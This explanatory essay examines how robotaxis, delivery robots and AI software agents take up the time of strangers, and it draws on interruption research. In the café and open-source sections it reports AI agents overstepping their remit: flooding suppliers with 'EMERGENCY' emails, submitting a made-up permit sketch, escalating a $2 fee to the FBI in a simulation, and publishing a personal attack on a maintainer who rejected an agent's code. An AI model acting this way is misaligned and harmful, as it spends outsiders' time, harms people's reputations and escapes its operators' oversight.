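Sharing staff between cities should help in a local emergency, because assistants can help cars in San Francisco while Phoenix is quiet. If all 829 cars in the outage area had asked for help at the example's blackout rate, and the rest of a 3,000-car fleet at its normal rate, Waymo would have needed about 61 assistants, slightly fewer than the 70 it reported in February. Waymo still fell behind during the outage, so the real surge was probably worse than the example's, or the requests took longer than a minute, or fewer suitable staff were available that evening.

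Hiring enough people for the worst hour of the year would mean paying most of them to sit idle the rest of the time. The requests in a surge share a cause, so dealing with that cause once is usually cheaper. Waymo can now mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives every car there the context it needs and reduces the number of requests. In the example, cutting each car's requests from one every 20 minutes back to one every 50 would help as much as hiring 28 people.

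### What Waymo conceded in March

A committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, held a hearing on the blackout on 2 March 2026. Waymo apologised for the disruption. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response programme, said the company took "full responsibility for the communication gaps" and called its delay in contacting the city unacceptable. Waymo had taken a different tone in its January filing, where it told the state regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the regulator's rulemaking to address.

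Cooper also explained why Waymo hadn't stopped the service sooner. Its protocol is to get riders to their destinations, so it did not immediately cancel trips in progress, and PG&E had been too optimistic about when the power would return. These are decent reasons, but each extra trip that helped a paying passenger also put more load on a system that was already delaying other people.

City officials said that removing stuck cars was not the city's job and that first responders should respond only to emergencies. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives acknowledged this and agreed that there was an overreliance on first responders. This is probably the most important concession on who should pay, although they did not offer to pay for the time already used.

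Besides the blackout marking, Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals. It told the hearing that it had adjusted the driving software, increased training for the people who answer the emergency hotline and set up a triage system for urgent problems. The supervisors also heard about a possible partnership with companies such as the delivery service DoorDash, whose workers could help stalled cars on the spot and would at least be paid for it.

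The alert and the blackout marking are well suited to the problems that arose in December, but it is harder to tell whether Waymo has enough people for the next surge. Its representatives would not say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote staff it had per car, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the hearing, compared the 50-minute wait with the 30 seconds that a new state law allows and said Waymo needed a workforce that could expand in emergencies.

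### The Fourth of July gridlock

The next surge came four months later, with a different cause. More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks on 4 July 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). Barmann's *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (2026) describes a long line of stalled Waymos blocking Edie Road, a key connecting road in the Presidio, a large park near the Golden Gate Bridge. More than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the show, and the gridlock trapped the city's shuttle buses, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026).

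Public accounts of that night mention crowds, traffic and flat batteries but not traffic lights that were out, so the fixes from December would probably have helped little. Faster answers from remote staff do not help a car with no charge left. Waymo has not said how many cars ran out of battery.

Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED that the cars sometimes travel in a long line, and that if the first one doesn't know what to do, the rest "turn into paperweights". The queue example ignores this kind of blocking, in which one car's problem holds up every car behind it, including those that didn't need help.

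Waymo was only one cause of the gridlock. ABC7 San Francisco's *Half-mile bus lines, crippling gridlock* (2026) reports that the city's transport agency apologised for its own failures and said it could not accommodate the 41,000 additional riders it saw that day. Rafael Mandelman, president of the Board of Supervisors, called the stalled Waymos one part of a "stew of bad things". Uber told the supervisors that 66% of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles per hour or less at 9 pm, twice as bad as on a busy air-show day the previous October. Uber, which competes with Waymo, blamed it for the slowdown, but slow traffic alone isn't evidence of who caused it.

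In mid-July, Lurie, until then a prominent supporter of robotaxis, asked California's transportation secretary for tougher statewide standards because the city has little power to set its own. He wanted companies to prove in tests and exercises, before they deploy, that they can handle major events. The proposals also include removing disabled cars quickly and sharing live data with local agencies, according to *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie calls for tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo* (Alvarez, 2026).

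More worryingly, Lurie's letter also cites reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff "did not work as designed" on 4 July. If an override fails, even a trained officer may have to wait for a tow truck. As reported in the press, the letter gives no number of failures, and Waymo's published replies do not address the claim. Waymo says it has successfully supported other big events, including the NBA All-Star Weekend and World Cup matches. Those events are decent evidence that crowds alone don't cause the cars to fail, but there could still be serious trouble on a few big days even if most go well.

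Mandelman has pushed state regulators to consider banning Waymos from the streets during major events. Smith told ABC7 that restrictions could work as a short-term solution in some situations but not as a permanent one, because people such as hospital staff still need to get to work. A smaller fleet near the venue might be a reasonable compromise for a fireworks show, since everyone knows the date in advance, but earthquakes are harder to plan for. After the blackout, Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety expert, told Axios that it was a preview of what would happen in an earthquake. He suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials.

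## What work do delivery robots and software agents leave to strangers?

Robotaxis mostly take up the time of police officers and firefighters. Delivery robots and software agents rely more on people with no training for the work and no duty to do it. Pedestrians push robots out of snow and step aside for them, while suppliers, officials and volunteers read messages that an agent wrote in seconds. Most of these tasks are small, and almost nobody records them.

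### Freeing a stuck robot

The delivery robots in most field studies are knee-high boxes on wheels that carry food or groceries along the pavement. Several of the studies followed robots from Starship Technologies. These weigh about 35 kg, so one person can usually free a stuck one with a push.

For the doctoral thesis *Inconsequential Encounters*, Dobrosovestnova (2025) watched Starship's robots in Tallinn for one to two hours a day on four days in December 2021. Passers-by helped a robot five times, or about once every 50 to 100 minutes of watching. Three freed robots from snow with a foot or a gentle push, one lifted an electric scooter out of a robot's path, and one pressed the button at a pedestrian crossing. The rate would be lower in most places, because heavy snow lay on the streets on two of the days and Dobrosovestnova often stood near a supermarket where about ten robots were parked.

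Most people seemed happy to help. Dobrosovestnova also collected 194 social media posts about the robots, many of which called them cute. One person even considered helping a moral duty. Others complained that helpers were giving the company free labour. Another objection was that helpers hide failures that developers need to see. They probably hide them only in part, since the company can still see from its own data that a robot stopped. But a robot that a stranger frees within a minute costs the company much less than one that waits for staff, so the company has less reason to fix the fault.

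*With a Little Help of Humans* (Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss, 2022), the first paper on these observations, concluded that human help is a reasonable way for robots to cope with the street but raises ethical questions when a commercial product partly depends on it.

Public employees have helped too, including police officers in Tallinn who stopped for a robot that was stuck in snow and that no pedestrian had helped, according to Estonian World's *Cops help a delivery robot cross the road in Tallinn*. The robot freed itself just as an officer got out of the car, and the officers then stopped traffic so it could cross. Their department posted the video on Facebook and encouraged residents to help robots cross the street.

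*Sharing the Sidewalk* (Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues, 2023) reports similar scenes from Pittsburgh, where the city tested robots from the startup Kiwibot in the second half of 2021. The researchers watched for 25 hours and interviewed eight pedestrians. One woman found a robot with a wheel stuck at the edge of the pavement. She studied it for about a minute, lifted it out, patted it and walked off smiling. She spent most of her effort working out what was wrong, because the robot gave her no information.

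In the last weeks of the study, stuck robots began to sound an alarm and display the words "HELP ME". A woman on a phone call went straight to one and pushed it out of a grate with her foot. The message made the problem easier to judge, but the alarm drew in a busy person who might otherwise have walked past. A clear request can therefore reduce how much attention each helper has to give while drawing attention from more people.

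Almost none of the robot trips in Pittsburgh's pilot were real deliveries. Residents placed nine orders, and Kiwibot simulated another 1,400 to create more encounters between robots and pedestrians. Passers-by couldn't tell which trips were real. One woman who saw a robot repeatedly turn back at a vacuum hose remarked that somebody must be missing a delivery, but the order was probably simulated. State law had already legalised the robots, so the city had a decent reason to test their effects before they spread. Still, the people who stopped to help were mostly taking part in a trial they didn't know about.

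### Making way for one that works

A robot also takes up attention when nothing has gone wrong. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, argue that rescues are a small part of what people do for delivery robots, and that most of the work consists of adjustments that hardly anybody notices. They followed Starship robots from the shop to the customer in Milton Keynes and Northampton, England, and recorded about 12 hours of video over three days.

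In one clip, a window cleaner sees a robot coming, stops work and makes room. The robot slows down in the gap, and the cleaner says "hurry up" and nudges it with a foot. In another, a restaurant worker is placing traffic cones around an open basement door. The worker pulls a trolley out of the robot's way and waits for it to pass before putting down the next cone. This delays the cone by about ten seconds, during which the opening is not fully marked. In a third, a pedestrian nearly trips over a robot that brakes sharply for no visible reason.

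Pelikan and colleagues call this "accommodation work" and point out that accommodating a robot doesn't mean accepting it. In *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a later paper on the same towns, Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti object to calling such encounters collaboration, because the people do most of the adjusting.

The pattern was similar in Seoul, where Cheon and Shin walked alongside robots for a week at each of two sites for *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026). The robots rarely moved to avoid anyone. They played a car horn or a recording of a polite voice asking people to let them through, and people moved aside. At the busier site, in the city centre, pedestrians walked fast and seldom looked down, so they often noticed a robot only at the last moment.

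These studies show what kinds of work people do, but not how much. The researchers chose clips to illustrate a type of encounter, and none measured the time an average pedestrian loses. Marohn recorded whether pedestrians in West Hollywood, California, swerved, stopped or changed speed near a robot, but considers the sample of 25 observations too small for firm conclusions. Weinberg and colleagues saw no near-collisions in Pittsburgh, where the pavements were fairly empty and the robots stopped for people.

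The small adjustments could still take more attention in total than the rescues. To use invented numbers, suppose a robot passes 150 people on each delivery and each person spends two seconds on it, for a total of five minutes. If one delivery in ten also needs a one-minute rescue, the rescues add an average of only six seconds per delivery.

However, most of those five minutes probably shouldn't count, because pedestrians constantly step around each other and a human courier would take up space too. A robot should be compared with that courier, who steps aside about as often as other people do, speeds up when someone is holding a door, and doesn't stop dead in front of people. The robot's attention cost is the extra adjustment people make because it does these things less.

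### Pedestrians who can't step aside

The people in the English videos turned sideways, squeezed past lamp posts and stepped to the kerb. Someone in a wheelchair often can't do any of these, and a blind pedestrian may not know that a robot is there. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) notes that delivery robots struggle with many of the same pavement features as people with mobility disabilities, and that the robots may become obstacles themselves.

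In Pittsburgh, the task force on disabilities told the city that its rule allowing up to an hour to move an electric scooter blocking the pavement was far too lenient. Weinberg and colleagues apply the same point to robots. An able-bodied pedestrian loses a second or two to a robot stopped in a narrow gap, while a wheelchair user may have to wait until someone moves it or turn back and find another route. An average over all pedestrians would hide this difference. During an earlier pilot in the city, a robot blocked a dropped kerb, which wheelchair users need to get on and off the road.

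Such complaints have continued as the fleets have grown. In September 2025, a widely shared video from West Hollywood showed a delivery robot getting in the way of a man on a mobility scooter, and the two collided.

The one wheelchair user whom Weinberg and colleagues interviewed liked the robots and gave them five out of five for safety, because they stopped and waited for her to move. But the researchers saw very few disabled people during the pilot and did no separate research with them, so her interview is weak evidence of what other disabled pedestrians think.

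Regulators have been slow to deal with this. A September 2025 workshop hosted by MassRobotics, a robotics organisation in Boston, started from the complaint that most rules treat robots as products, vehicles or pilot projects and leave out the members of the public who never consented to them. For example, *Autonomous Delivery Robots in Dense Urban Environments* (Pelikan, Rudmark and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sweden puts delivery robots in the same class of motorised equipment as motorbikes. If Stockholm used that class to ban robots from its narrowest pavements and streets, it would ban motorbikes there too. The researchers are now following the city's first unaccompanied fleet for two years, through snow, ice and dark winters, which should tell them more than a few days of filming.

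### What the same work costs when the operator buys it

A Waymo can't drive off with a door open, so the company pays gig workers to close it. In early 2026, DoorDash offered a driver in Atlanta $6.25 to go to a Waymo less than a mile away and close its door, plus $5 once the door was shut. The driver could earn $11.25 for a task about as hard as pushing a robot out of the snow, which people in Tallinn did for free.

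The $11.25 is a better estimate of what the operator saves when a stranger does the job than of what the stranger loses. Most of it presumably pays for the trip to the car, and a passer-by is already there. The operator can save a lot even if the stranger loses only a few seconds, which makes it tempting to rely on free help.

Paying for help also gives the operator a reason to need less of it. Waymo has said that its future vehicles will be able to close their own doors. It might have added that feature anyway, but having to pay someone each time a door needs closing strengthens the case for it.

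Some robot designers are looking for better ways to get free help. *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* (2024) describes bystanders' help as a potential way to improve how urban robots operate, and *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) proposes using playful requests to get it. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study, researchers gave a robot a peephole through which passers-by could read what it was unsure about. They recorded 29 cases in which people helped, 27 of them after looking inside. Many laughed, and groups were especially delighted when the robot, controlled by a hidden researcher, moved off. One participant disliked the idea and thought a robot should either work or not.

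These designs are defensible because someone who chooses to help a robot and enjoys it has lost little, and a well-designed request saves people the time of working out what is wrong. But the enjoyment may depend on novelty. People will probably enjoy helping the tenth robot of the week less than the first, and by then the operator may have planned its staffing around their help.

### A café in Stockholm with an AI manager

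Software agents can take up the attention of people who are nowhere near them. An AI agent called Mona began running a café in Stockholm's Vasastan district on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today (2026). Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, gave it a lease, starting capital and the task of making a profit. Human baristas make the coffee. Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model, handles nearly everything else, including hiring, permits, suppliers and stock, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026).

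The agent made many mistakes that mainly cost Andon money. It ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and 6,000 napkins. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". PC Gamer reported that it also messaged them outside working hours. That is an imposition, but the baristas at least have an employer, a wage and somebody to complain to.

Other mistakes took up the time of people who didn't work for Andon. The café needed a police permit for outdoor seating. The police's online service didn't require BankID, the electronic ID needed for many Swedish services, so Mona could apply without a human. It attached a sketch it had generated without ever having seen the street outside. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona eventually got the permit. When Mona made a mistake in an order, it often sent the supplier several emails with the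 subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order.

These details come from Andon's own account, as quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Simon Willison, a software developer and widely read commentator on AI, enjoyed the story of the eggs but objected to the rest. He doesn't think it is ethical to run experiments that "steal time from people" who have not opted in, and he wants a human to stay involved whenever an agent's actions affect outsiders.

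Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon's technical team, told AFP that the company expects AI to play a big part in the job market and wants to use the experiment to find out beforehand which ethical questions arise, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. Andon is sceptical of Willison's remedy. Its Y Combinator company profile, *Andon Labs*, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage" and describes its goal as organisations that run safely without them. If a person approved every email, Andon would learn less about what an unsupervised agent does.

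Andon could have predicted some of what happened, though. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview, its founders describe an earlier test in which a Claude model ran a simulated vending machine. The model decided to close the business, saw that a fee of $2 a day was still leaving its account and reported this to the FBI as cybercrime. When no reply came, it wrote again in capitals with an urgent notice of unauthorised charges. Nobody lost any time, because the FBI address was part of the simulation. Mona runs on a different and much newer model, but the test had already shown that an agent might send alarming emails about small problems.

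Andon has also tested an agent on people who knew about it. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, agreed to host Andon's first real vending machine in its offices. Andon could similarly have asked a few suppliers in advance whether they would deal with an AI manager, perhaps for a fee, though this would be harder to do with the police.

The harm in Stockholm was probably small. Human café owners also send in poor sketches and change their orders, and the suppliers earned money from the café. Nobody has published how many emails the suppliers got or how long the police spent on the application. But an Andon employee could have compared the sketch with the street in a minute or two, while an official had to open the application, find the problem and write back. A screen in the café shows its revenue and balance in real time, but neither figure includes the official's time.

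### Thank-you letters, bug reports and code

Willison compares the café with a December 2025 incident involving AI Village, a project that gives several AI agents their own computers and email accounts and lets the public watch them pursue open-ended goals. The agents were trying to perform acts of kindness, and one sent an unsolicited thank-you email to Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language. Pike was furious and said so publicly.

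One unwanted email takes little time to delete, and Willison considers the café's messages much worse because their recipients had to act on them. Pike seems to have been angry more about what the email stood for than about the seconds it took. The organisers responded by instructing the agents not to send unsolicited emails, an easy fix they could have made before the agents got email accounts.

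Volunteers who maintain free software have a harder problem, because they can't ignore their messages. Curl, a data transfer tool, runs on billions of devices, and for years the project paid rewards to people who found security flaws in it. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of the year's reports were worthless AI output and that only about one in twenty described a real vulnerability. Three or four members of a seven-person team each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report.

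Even at the low end of those ranges, three people each spend half an hour on each of 20 reports, or 30 hours in total, for every real flaw they find. AI is responsible for only part of this work, since people also send bad reports without its help. But a fabricated report can look as detailed as a real one, and the team has to check every report because any of them might describe a flaw that puts all those devices at risk. Dispatchers in Austin face much the same problem when they treat every silent robotaxi passenger as a possible heart attack.

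AI-assisted reports can also be useful. Later in 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to search curl's code and sent the project long lists of possible problems, which led to about 50 fixes. His reports helped because the tools were better and he knew enough to judge what they found.

In February 2026, an agent apparently acting with little supervision submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because the project requires a human who understands the change. He had also set that task aside for new human contributors. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice.

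Dealing with the attack took far longer than rejecting the code, which probably took a few minutes. A firefighter who finds a stuck Waymo knows which company to call, but Shambaugh had nobody to complain to at first because the agent's account did not identify its operator.

### Why asking costs less than checking

The police, suppliers and curl's maintainers all face the same problem. An agent can produce a request with almost no effort, but the recipient has to read it to find out whether it matters. When a plausible bug report took a person a day to write, the effort was some evidence that the sender had found something. A model can write one in a minute, so a plausible report no longer provides that evidence.

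Suppose that sending a message costs the sender c, that a successful message earns the sender G, and that a share p of messages succeed. Sending is profitable as long as pG is greater than c, so a sender who cares only about profit will keep sending until p falls to c/G. Recipients then read G/c messages for every one that succeeds. If the cost of sending falls by half, they may have to read twice as many for each success.

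With invented numbers, let a success be worth $10 to the sender and let each message take 30 seconds to read:

| | Written by a person | Written by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of sending one message | $2 | $0.01 |
| Lowest success rate that still pays | 1 in 5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Reading time for each success | 2.5 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |

Spam shows what happens when messages are nearly free to send. In *The Economics of Spam* (2012), Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Society lost about $100 for every dollar the senders gained. If anything, that ratio is too low, because the costs covered only the United States and the $200 million was revenue, not profit.

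That figure is old and describes people who knew they were a nuisance, so it is weak evidence of the size of the problem with AI agents today. Most senders of agents' messages presumably want the messages to be useful, and some are, such as the real orders that the café's suppliers got along with the emergencies. Better models should raise the share of messages worth reading, but they also make it attractive to send more.

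Recipients can also use AI to sort their messages, as spam filters do. This should help a lot with obvious rubbish but less with subtly wrong reports, and a volunteer project then has to run the filter and deal with its mistakes. The other options are to make sending more expensive, though it is unclear who could charge the senders, or to make it less rewarding. Curl did the latter when it stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. In the model, this reduces G and removes the reason to send reports with a tiny chance of success. It also ended payments to researchers whose reports were correct.

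## What does an interruption cost the person interrupted?

After freeing a stuck robot or rejecting a worthless bug report, people have to get back to what they were doing. Psychologists' experiments show that an interruption of a few seconds can cause mistakes, although many interruptions do little measurable harm. The best-known figure, 23 minutes to refocus, comes from a study that didn't measure refocusing time.

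### How people find their place again

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, proposed an explanation that several later experiments tested. They define a goal as a mental record of something a person intends to do. Each goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal comes to mind and directs behaviour.

Suppose a firefighter is connecting a hose when an officer asks for help with a stuck robotaxi:

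1. The firefighter turns to the car. The goal of connecting the hose begins to lose activation, and the goal of moving the car gains it.
2. The car drives off. The goal of moving it fades gradually, so for a while it still competes with the hose. Altmann and Trafton call the expected activation of the strongest competing goal the interference level.
3. The firefighter tries to pick up where they left off. If the hose goal is above the interference level, it will probably come to mind. If it is below, something else probably will. Activation also fluctuates at random, so the wrong goal sometimes comes up even when the right one is stronger on average.
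4. A cue, such as the sight of the half-connected hose, can raise the hose goal above its competitors again.

The cue helps only if the firefighter linked it to the goal before turning away and if it is still there afterwards. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) tested this by interrupting people who were solving simple puzzles. Those who had a moment to prepare before the interruption lost less time when they resumed. People found it harder to recover the goal if the visual cues changed during the interruption.

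The model also implies that concentrating hard on an interruption makes it harder to drop later, because the effort that makes the new goal dominant also makes it compete more strongly with other goals afterward.

Altmann and Trafton question an assumption many psychologists had made, that the mind keeps goals in a stack and finishing one uncovers the one beneath. If the mind worked this way, going back to a task would take almost no effort. They argue that researchers adopted the stack as a simplification and later mistook it for a finding. They tested their own model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that forces people to set goals aside and return to them. The test is good evidence about memory but weaker evidence about interruptions from outside, because the puzzle itself determines when people switch.

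The resumption lag, the time a person takes to resume a task after an interruption, measures the effort of recovering a goal. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) reports three experiments with interruptions of up to a minute. People took longer to resume after longer and more demanding interruptions, as the model predicts.

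### Mistakes after a few seconds

An interruption can do harm even when the resumption lag is short. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014), 300 students repeated a seven-step procedure in an order given by the letters of the word UNRAVEL. Each step was a simple choice, such as whether a character was red or yellow. Every six steps or so, the task disappeared, and the student had to type a few characters before continuing from the same place.

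| | Typing four characters | Typing two letters |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 200 | 100 |
| Average length of interruption | 4.4 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| Wrong step chosen just after an interruption | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Wrong step chosen on the next four steps | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The longer interruptions therefore caused about one extra error for every 25 interruptions, and the shorter ones about one for every 43. The students lost almost no time. The first step after a longer interruption took 0.3 seconds more than usual, and the first step after a shorter one took no extra time. Counting only lost time would miss most of this harm, which could matter a lot in a procedure where a skipped step is dangerous.

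Once the students had chosen the right step, they performed it as accurately as before, so the interruptions seem to have made them lose their place in the task without reducing their concentration in general.

Fading memory alone cannot explain the errors, because the shorter interruptions lasted no longer than an ordinary step. Altmann and colleagues suggest that each step normally brings the next one to mind, and that shifting attention disrupts this process. If they are right, keeping interruptions short will help less than one might expect.

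The task was unusually likely to produce such errors, though, because nothing on the screen showed which step came next. Altmann and colleagues note that earlier studies usually found the opposite pattern: people took longer to resume but made no more mistakes, possibly because richer displays let them work out where they had left off. A firefighter can usually see whether a hose is connected, but has to remember whether they have already told the commander about a gas leak.

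### Faster work and more stress

*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) found that people can finish interrupted work sooner than uninterrupted work. Forty-eight people, mostly German students, played a human resources manager returning from holiday to a full inbox. Each participant answered three sets of 12 emails. During two sets, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes with a question. Some questions were about human resources and others were unrelated, such as how many hot dogs 240 employees would need.

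Participants took an average of 22.8 minutes without interruptions and between 20 and 21 minutes with them, not counting the time spent on the supervisor's questions. They made about the same number of errors either way. Their emails were a word or two shorter when they were interrupted, although the difference was clear only when the questions concerned human resources. When interrupted, they rated their stress at just over 9 on a 20-point scale, compared with 7 for uninterrupted work, and reported more frustration and effort.

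Mark and colleagues think people sped up to make up for the time they expected to lose. Faster work between questions may have hidden a resumption lag after each one. So the result does not show that interruptions save time, and the figures exclude the time spent on the interruptions.

This way of coping also depends on the job, because a paramedic treating a gunshot wound has less freedom to shorten the task than someone writing an email. Someone who can't save time elsewhere will probably finish late, make more mistakes or hand part of the work to a colleague.

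The stress result is also uncertain. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, a 2010 working paper, reports that interruptions made the work take longer but did not affect stress, the reverse of the earlier result on both points. The effect of an interruption may vary with the task and with how freely people can change their pace.

### Where the 23 minutes come from

Gloria Mark, who also led the email experiment, is a source for the 23-minute figure that articles about productivity often quote, but not for their claim that a single interruption takes away 23 minutes of concentration. UC Irvine's *Forbes* excerpt, for example, interprets the figure this way when it says Mark found that it takes over 23 minutes "to fully regain focus" on the original task.

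Researchers followed 36 managers, analysts, developers and other workers in their offices for about three days each, timing their activities to the second. Gloria Mark, one of the researchers, told Gallup that people resumed 81.9% of their interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. In between, they worked on about two other tasks.

The 23 minutes are therefore the time people spent away from a task, including the interruption itself. They probably spent most of it on ordinary work. *The Challenges of Multitasking*, a set of slides (Mark, 2008), reports that people worked on an average of 1.92 other projects before returning, and that the average stretch on one project lasted about ten and a half minutes. Multiplying the two gives about 20 minutes, which leaves roughly three minutes for everything else. Multiplying averages is too crude, though, for those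 three minutes to serve as an estimate of refocusing time.

The standard deviation was nearly 54 minutes, more than twice the average, so a few very long absences must have pulled the average up, and the typical absence was probably shorter. But the average leaves out the 18% of interrupted work that people did not resume that day.

Misreading the figure would badly distort an estimate of attention cost. Adding 23 minutes of "refocusing" for each of the five people in the invented head count for Austin would raise the total from 15 person-minutes to about 130, and almost 90% of that would come from a number that measured something else. The 0.3 seconds from the UNRAVEL experiment would be no better, because moving a car at a shooting is nothing like typing four characters.

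The office workers still told the researchers that reorienting was hard. Mark told Gallup that an interruption often leaves new windows on the screen or new papers on the desk, which makes it harder to reconstruct the earlier work. This fits Altmann and Trafton's account of cues. But in one analysis Mark set aside interruptions of two minutes or less as "non-significant", reasoning that people should be able to reorient after them. The UNRAVEL results suggest that this assumption is too generous for work that has to follow a strict sequence.

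### What happens in hospitals

Hospitals are probably the closest well-studied setting to a fire scene or a dispatch room. *Teaching and evaluating multitasking ability in emergency medicine residents* similarly compares emergency doctors to police radio dispatchers, who have to break off routine calls when an urgent one comes in. However, many of the hospital studies are observational, so they can show that errors and interruptions occur together but can't fully establish that one causes the other.

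For *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Woods and colleagues, 2010), observers watched 98 nurses prepare and give drugs on six wards in Sydney, then checked what they had seen against the patients' charts. Errors were more frequent and more serious when nurses were interrupted more often. But according to a summary from Macquarie University, nurses made about three clinical errors for every ten drugs they gave even when nobody interrupted them, so removing every interruption would not prevent most of the errors.

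For *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue* (2018), Westbrook, Raban and colleagues shadowed 36 doctors in a Sydney emergency department for 120 hours. The doctors faced about eight interruptions an hour. Pharmacists who had not seen the observers' notes then checked 239 of the doctors' medication orders.

The doctors made clinical errors, such as choosing the wrong drug or dose, 2.8 times as often when someone interrupted them while they were prescribing. This estimate rests on only 27 clinical errors, and the data are compatible with 1.2 to 6.5 times. The same analysis found that doctors who had slept less than usual made 16 times as many clinical errors, which is hard to believe and suggests that the model is unstable with so few errors. The finding that interruptions increase clinical errors is therefore more believable than the estimate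 of how much.

A sicker patient may also prompt more questions from colleagues and need a harder prescription, so interruptions and errors could rise together without one causing the other. Harder prescriptions may take longer to write, leaving more time for interruptions. Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for patients' ages and the department's workload, but these adjustments don't capture everything that makes a case difficult.

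Simulations avoid this problem because the researcher decides who gets interrupted. Westbrook and colleagues describe one in which every anaesthetist who responded immediately to an interruption then failed to check a blood product before giving it to the patient. This looks much like losing one's place in the UNRAVEL task, though the stakes are far higher.

Other experiments did not find that interruptions harmed performance. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three of them. In *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation*, emergency doctors read a heart trace while listening to a student describe another patient, and switching tasks did not make them less accurate at spotting a heart attack. Outside medicine, *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* found that interrupting people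 while they gathered information for a choice did not make the outcome worse overall, apparently because they remembered enough of what they had seen.

The evidence is mixed on whether interruptions impair people's judgement or only make them lose their place. The UNRAVEL results and the experiments on diagnosis are consistent with people only losing their place. The Sydney doctors, however, made more errors of judgement when interrupted, but not more slips in paperwork, such as missing units or unapproved abbreviations. Westbrook and colleagues suggest that choosing the drug is the hardest part of prescribing and therefore the easiest to disrupt. Given these conflicting results, nobody can say with much confidence which kind of mistake an interrupted firefighter would make.

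The systematic review *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work* found that interruptions were associated with higher mental workload, reduced situational awareness and delays. Only one of the studies it covered linked interruptions to a higher rate of errors, and few tested the mental processes that are supposed to explain these effects.

### When most alarms are false

False alarms can also weaken the response to real ones, a problem nurses and doctors call alarm fatigue. In psychology experiments, people quickly learn to ignore alarms that are usually false or to answer them more slowly, according to *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, a study from a children's hospital.

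In that study, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues looked for the same effect in real nurses by reviewing 210 hours of video and about 5,000 alarms. The Hospitalist reported that only 13% of alarms in intensive care and 1% on the ordinary ward required action. Nurses took longer to reach the bedside when they had recently been exposed to more alarms that required no action.

This is also an association. A nurse with several unstable patients will hear more alarms and have less time to answer them. A slow response can also be sensible. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study* describes later research in which 38 nurses had a median response time of 10.4 minutes. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms, or one in 235, needed action. Alarms came about every three minutes of video, so a nurse who rushed to each one would have little time for other work. The danger is that nurses may be unable to tell by sound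 which alarms need action.

Most sleeper calls turn out to be harmless too, but each firefighter probably gets too few of them to become numb the way a ward nurse might. The calls could still lose urgency through their reputation, because a crew that hears "sleeper" over the radio may expect a harmless case before arriving.

Austin's dispatchers limit this risk by assuming the worst when they send a crew. Nobody has published a comparison of response times for sleeper calls and other medical calls, so it is unclear whether crews have started to slow down.

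People who receive many messages from software agents may be the closer parallel to the hospital ward. A supplier who has received several "EMERGENCY" emails from the Stockholm café's AI manager has good reason to wait longer before opening the next one.

### Interruptions that do little harm, or some good

Some interruptions bring information that matters more than the task they interrupt. The heart-trace study notes that a doctor may have to stop listening to a student because a new trace shows a patient having a heart attack. A call about a robotaxi passenger who really has collapsed is a good interruption for the same reason, even though it takes up a fire crew's time.

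Office workers told Mark's team that interruptions related to their current work were helpful, and called them "interaction" rather than distraction. But in the email experiment, questions about human resources were no less disruptive than questions about hot dogs. People may judge work-related interruptions by their usefulness and overlook how disruptive they are.

An interruption can also help someone whose attention has started to drift. Altmann and colleagues cite research suggesting that interruptions sometimes reduce errors by raising alertness or prompting people to change their approach. This is most plausible for dull monitoring work, so it does little to justify a robotaxi interrupting a firefighter at a fire.

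Timing also matters. Mark found that people who sat close to their colleagues were interrupted more often but worked longer before switching tasks. Their colleagues could hear when a phone call ended and waited until then to interrupt. A software agent could usually wait for a convenient moment too, but a stuck robotaxi can't, because it becomes a problem as soon as its software fails. An agent's email about napkins does the least harm if it arrives in a batch with the supplier's other routine orders.

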